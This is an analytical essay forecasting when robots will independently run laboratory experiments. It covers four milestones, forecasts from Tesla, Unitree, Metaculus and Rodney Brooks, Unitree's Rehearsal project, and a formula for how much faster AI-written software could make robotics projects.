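Remote laboratories could reduce the delay by approving a range of experiments instead of each one separately. In the stem-cell search, Kanda and colleagues fixed the cells, the seven parameters and their limits before the robot started, so a single review could have covered all 143 conditions. Under such an approval, an agent could change doses and timings within those limits, but it would have to wait for a person to approve adding a new gene.

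## Forecasts of when robots will run experiments

Approving a range of experiments in advance is only useful once a robot can carry them out. Forecasts for capable robots run from 2027 to well after 2036, partly because forecasters are predicting very different achievements. Robot makers and forecasting sites mostly give dates for factory work, chores or AI in general, none of which requires a robot that can run an experiment.

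### Four milestones

The question is easier to answer if it is split into four achievements, each with its own date.

1. Known protocol: a general-purpose robot completes one protocol that it has practised, without help.
2. New laboratory: it completes the same protocol in a laboratory it has never seen, with different benches and instruments.
3. New experiment: it designs an experiment there, runs it and interprets the result.
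4. Weeks of work: it continues for several weeks without an intervention.

Robots may not reach these milestones in this order. A humanoid might be able to repeat one protocol for a month, as fixed machines already do, before it can design an experiment.

Each forecast date also needs a success rate, because a robot that completes a protocol 90% of the time could arrive years after the first filmed success. A robot that succeeds only 10% of the time has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of giving its makers at least one success to film in 20 tries.

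People also have to agree on what counts as help. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, points out that Waymo's driverless taxis still depend on remote staff to answer the cars' requests. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests that some answers came late, and stationary taxis blocked junctions. Laboratory robots could likewise appear independent for months, then stall when too many of them need help at once.

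### General AI, robot sales and household chores

*When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, requires a single system to meet several conditions. One is an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to expose the system as a machine. Another is a robotics test, in which the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions written for people. One demonstration is enough, and the robot can have any shape.

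In early 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was April 2030, and forecasters gave the system a 25% chance of arriving by 10 October 2026. In July 2026 the question was still open, and the median was October 2032. Because the system must meet every condition, consistent forecasters would expect the robotics condition to be met by that date or earlier.

Assembling the model would be good evidence of skill with small parts. It would be weaker evidence that the robot could handle cells or acids, because the model's parts are dry, stay where the robot puts them, and can usually be removed if misplaced.

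Production forecasts cover how many humanoids companies will make, rather than when the robots will run experiments. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. If that continued, they would make 64,000 in 2026, 256,000 in 2027 and about a million in 2028. Tesla's target of 20,000 a week, or about a million a year, would match the whole industry's projected output for 2028.

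Robots can sell well without being able to do laboratory work, though. The basic version of Unitree's G1, for example, has no hands. According to Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X ‘Kung Fu Legend Guardian’*, Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, says the company has made 10,000 to 20,000 G1s since May 2024 and calls the G1 the world's best-selling humanoid.

Production could eventually grow faster if humanoids helped build more humanoids. Epoch AI expects them to assemble robots, speed up factory construction and produce training data, but only after companies have deployed many capable ones. Its analysis assumes that people still run the factories and doesn't model a superintelligent AI in charge. This feedback probably won't lead to the first experiments run by robots, because humanoids would need many of the same handling skills for this work as for experiments.

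Household forecasts are closer to the second milestone because both involve unfamiliar places. Wang defines the "ChatGPT moment" for robots as completing about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings with only spoken or written instructions, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robots may reach 'ChatGPT moment' in about two to three years* (2026). Robots are far below that in evaluations cited by Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, where they completed 12% of household tasks, according to Báo Mới's *Công ty Trung Quốc phát triển hệ thống AI*. Figure's robots reached 56% in unfamiliar homes, but only on three chores they had already practised.

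Even Wang's standard would be too low for most protocols. If a protocol needs ten skills and a robot has an independent 80% chance of having each one, its chance of having all ten is only about 11% (0.8¹⁰). Household tasks also allow larger errors than experiments do, since a towel folded a centimetre out of line is still usable.

### Tesla's targets

Tesla has been forecasting for years when its Optimus robots will be put to work. Morris (2024) reports that in April 2024 Elon Musk expected the robots to be working in Tesla's factories by the end of the year, with deliveries to other companies starting in 2025. By July, he had pushed back useful factory work to 2025 and high production for other companies to 2026.

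Tesla also missed a target of having thousands of robots in its factories by the end of 2025, according to Electrek. Verdict cited a report that Tesla had built only hundreds, against a goal of 5,000 for the year.

Musk was more cautious in 2026. In January he predicted that early production would be "agonizingly slow" (Fortune, 2026). In October he pushed deliveries to other companies back to late 2027. The first customers will probably be industrial companies with dangerous, repetitive or continuous work, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026), so a laboratory might have to wait longer.

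It is also uncertain when Tesla will reach its target of 20,000 robots a week. TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* (2026) reports that it could do so by 2027. Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Reverses After-Hours Gains As Tesla Cuts Full-Year Capex Guidance* (2026) reports that Musk says it could take more than a year and expects growth to be slow and bumpy at first.

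In the 30 months from April 2024 to October 2026, Tesla's target for deliveries to outside customers slipped by at least 24 months, from 2025 to late 2027. If it kept slipping at that rate, 0.8 months every month, each month would bring deliveries only 0.2 months closer. The remaining 14 months would then take 70, and deliveries would start in 2032. That is probably too pessimistic, because Tesla now has a high-volume production line running, but a delay into 2028 or 2029 wouldn't be surprising given this record.

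### Unitree's changing forecasts

Wang has also changed his forecasts several times. In April 2024, he expected at least one company to have a fairly general robot model by the end of 2025. According to Sun (2025) in *General-Purpose Large Models for Robots Will be Achieved by Yearend*, he described robots that would learn factory tasks after a little teaching.

VLAs such as π0.5 had appeared by the end of 2025, so the forecast was partly right. But in August 2026 Wang said Unitree's robots still needed retraining for every new task (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from*). A year earlier, he had thought the necessary AI could be as little as one to three years away (The Star, 2025, *Humanoid robots still lack AI technology, Unitree CEO says*).

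| Forecast made | Time until the breakthrough | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | By the end of 2025, but possibly 3–5 years or longer | Sun |
| August 2025 | As little as 1–3 years; 5 at the latest | The Star; Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| August 2026 | 2–3 years at the fastest; 5 or even 10 at the slowest | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| October 2026 | Possibly in 2027; most likely within 1–3 years | Global Times |

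Wang's most cautious forecast came the day after Unitree's shares started trading, when he had an obvious reason to sound confident. He became more optimistic in October, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Unitree tried GPT-6 on its robots. The change may therefore reflect new evidence as well as salesmanship.

The claim that Unitree's robots could clean rooms on request from 2027 also dates from October. According to Báo Mới's *Robot hình người sắp biết tự viết mã, tự cải thiện*, this would require connecting AI models to robots' sensors and movements much more accurately, and Wang called 2028 more realistic.

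Unitree has given later dates elsewhere. Irving Chen, a Unitree director, said in July 2026 that the breakthrough could be two to five years away, according to Nikkei Asia's *China’s Unitree says “GPT moment” for robots remains years away*. Notebookcheck reports that Unitree aims for a general-purpose humanoid model by 2030, based on the filing for its share listing.

Other founders share Wang's optimism. The founder of Galbot expects that around 2028 robots will handle 70% to 80% of everyday tasks without special training, according to The Next Web's *Unitree’s founder says robots are nearing a ‘ChatGPT moment’*. The founder of X Square Robot, another Chinese start-up, thinks a breakthrough could come in about a year. These founders all sell robots or raise money to build them, and they know one another's forecasts, so their agreement is fairly weak evidence.

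### Brooks's later dates

Rodney Brooks, who doubts that robots can learn dexterity from video without touch, expects slower progress. In Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, two of his robot forecasts from 2018 are still open:

- Dexterous hands will become generally available no earlier than 2030, and by 2040, he hopes.
- A robot that can get around almost any American home, including steps and clutter, will exist as an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and as an affordable one no earlier than 2035.

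In 2025 he added that the dexterity of robots in everyday use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though he allowed that it may improve markedly before then. He also expects walking humanoids to stay too dangerous to work near people unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanism.

Brooks says his predictions have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. In mid-2026 he marked two more robot forecasts as correct, 18 months early. He had predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with a range of physical tasks, or routinely carry parcels from a vehicle into a home. He is probably right about both. However, he scores his own forecasts, and a "no earlier than" forecast is easier to get right than a date for a breakthrough, because it stays correct as long as nothing happens.

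Some of Brooks's objections to robot makers' claims also look out of date. In January 2026, he wrote that their humanoids had not demonstrated practical work, ran for only minutes and couldn't recharge themselves. By then, Figure had reported that its robots had worked at BMW, and it says the Figure 03 can run for hours and recharge itself. Brooks's list doesn't address these claims, which are the company's own.

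His forecasts are mainly about products, but a research group needs only one working robot. The group could reach the first milestone with a fragile hand that an engineer repairs every evening, even if no factory would buy that hand.

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks also argues that people confuse the speed of research with the speed of adoption. He estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and that widespread use takes another 20 years or more for software and even longer for hardware. He saw a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway in 1987, but Waymo's taxis are still a tiny share of American traffic.

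The research estimate is the relevant one for a first robot experiment, but the dates it gives depend on the starting year. Counting from the release of Google's RT-2 in 2023 gives 2033 to 2043. An earlier starting point would be just as reasonable, because robot learning is much older than RT-2. One reader asked whether generative AI was shortening these cycles. Brooks replied that in all his examples, people had wrongly believed their own time was different.

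### Unitree's Rehearsal project

Unitree is trying to shorten one of these cycles with a project called Unitree Rehearsal. Wang presented it in October 2026 and called it the company's most important initiative of the year. Xataka's *La carrera entre China y EEUU por los humanoides* describes how it works.

1. AI agents search for relevant research papers.
2. They write control code for a robot.
3. They test the code and train the robot's policy in simulation.
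4. The best results go to real robots for checking.
5. A separate evaluation system scores the results, with help from people where necessary, and the agents start another round.

Engineers now collect the data, train the models and adjust the robot's behaviour, and they may have to redo much of this when the robot moves somewhere new. An automated loop that did this work overnight would be very useful in a laboratory whose protocols keep changing.

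So far Unitree has shown little more than a proof of concept. It has not published how much time Rehearsal saves or how well the resulting skills work in new places.

Unitree's robots have also painted pictures using GPT-6 without training for that task, according to Dir.bg's *Хуманоидни роботи на Unitree вече рисуват и играят шах без предварително обучение*. The robots changed the brush water and mixed pigments, which is similar to some laboratory work. Unitree showed videos instead of a live demonstration. The painting is evidence for GPT-6's abilities, but not for Rehearsal, which is meant to develop new control software.

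Unitree founder Wang says automated self-improvement has been slower in robotics than in large AI models (Global Times, *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before*, 2026). Those models can improve through a largely automatic cycle of collecting data, training and scoring. Robots also have to touch things, and Wang says the main bottleneck is still the last small error in reaching for an object.

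### Why AI might speed up robotics

The case for rapid acceleration starts from the premise that software holds robots back more than their bodies do. Two improvements that didn't require better robot hands are good evidence for this. Wang, Dang and colleagues nearly doubled Astra's success on simulated tasks by changing the software around it, without any robot training. Figure's pretraining on human video also helped robots succeed far more often in unfamiliar homes.

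The argument also depends on AI agents being able to take over the engineers' work. Coding agents have already added abilities to laboratory equipment, doing much of the work while the robot is idle. If their next versions write better controllers, simulators and training programs, one company could test hundreds of ideas in the time it now takes to test a few.

Wang adds that improvements could build on one another, because more useful robots would collect more real-world data, which would improve the models and make the robots more useful still. This cycle is plausible, but it can't start properly until robots are useful enough for customers to keep them running.

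### Why physical work might set the pace

People who expect slower progress point to the physical side of robotics. A co-founder of the Chinese chip maker Moore Threads said in November 2026 that embodied AI was still behind expectations because data is scarce and hardware is expensive. A forum post on robot learning, *Embodied Intelligence Upgraded*, lists other problems with training on real robots: low efficiency, manual scene resets, and risks to safety and reliability.

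The shortage of data is easing in some areas. Figure's collection of human videos has grown from 16 million to 37.5 million, according to TechRadar. But ordinary video doesn't record force or touch.

Progress on wear and hardware design is harder to speed up. An AI model may propose a better finger joint in an hour, but someone still has to make it, fit it and use it until it breaks. Owens reports that Tesla was still working through different designs of Optimus in October 2026. Safety approval adds more delay, and the main standard for balancing robots may not be published until 2028.

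Companies can run some physical tests in parallel. Wang says Unitree could easily manage 10,000 robots for testing. At the G1's starting price of $13,500, they would be worth $135 million, about 15% of the $900 million Unitree raised from its share listing. A skill that needed 20,000 hours of practice would take one robot more than two years, but 10,000 robots could in theory do it in two hours.

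However, the robots would need to learn from attempts happening at once. If each robot also needed a person for one minute in every ten, Unitree would need 1,000 people on duty. A seal that usually fails after 2,000 hours of use probably wouldn't fail in any of the robots during a two-hour test.

### How much faster a project becomes

A simple formula shows why the two sides can reach such different conclusions. Suppose software takes up a share *f* of a project's time and AI makes that part *k* times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project becomes *S* times as fast:

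*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

A hypothetical two-year project to build a new robot hand and teach it to open sample tubes might spend 12 months on software, seven on making and redesigning the hand, three on wear tests and two on a safety review. If AI made the software work ten times as fast, that work would take 1.2 months and the whole project 13.2, about 1.8 times as fast as before. Even if the software work took no time, the project would still take 12 months.

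| Software's share of the time | Software 3 times as fast | Software 10 times as fast | Instant software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.25 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 5 times |

Much of the disagreement is therefore about software's share of the time. The formula also assumes the steps happen one after another. If the engineers in the example wrote the software while others built and tested the hand, the project would already take only 12 months, and faster coding wouldn't shorten it.

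The formula leaves out the fact that better software can also reduce the physical work. Accurate simulation might rule out most bad designs before anyone makes them. If it halved the physical part of the two-year project, from 12 months to six, and the software part still took 1.2 months, the project would take 7.2 months, which is 3.3 times as fast.

### What this means for each milestone

AI could bring the first milestone forward a great deal, because most of the remaining work is training, control software and error recovery. Suitable arms and hands are already on sale, and a supervised research robot doesn't need a published safety standard. Touch is one physical bottleneck, because better software can't fully make up for missing force measurements.

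Robots may reach the second milestone soon after the first if they learn their skills from varied data, but much later if they need new recordings for each laboratory. Agents such as those in Rehearsal could help by adapting their programs on site.

The length of the experiment itself often limits how quickly a robot can reach the third milestone. An AI model can propose a cell-culture experiment in minutes, but each round of Kanda and colleagues' stem-cell search took 40 to 45 days. Five rounds would take at least 200 days, however quickly the robot worked. A robot could demonstrate the same ability much faster with a chemical reaction that finishes in an hour.

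The fourth milestone is the hardest to speed up. TechRadar reports that a Figure 03 recently walked on a treadmill for nine days straight, which is encouraging evidence about the reliability of its legs but doesn't test its hands. If the robot had no failures, we can be 95% confident only that its average time between failures is above about 72 hours.

Better software doesn't shorten a test that has to run for weeks. If engineers needed ten consecutive four-week trials to find and fix the faults that appear late in a run, the trials would take 40 weeks, even if an AI agent corrected every fault instantly.
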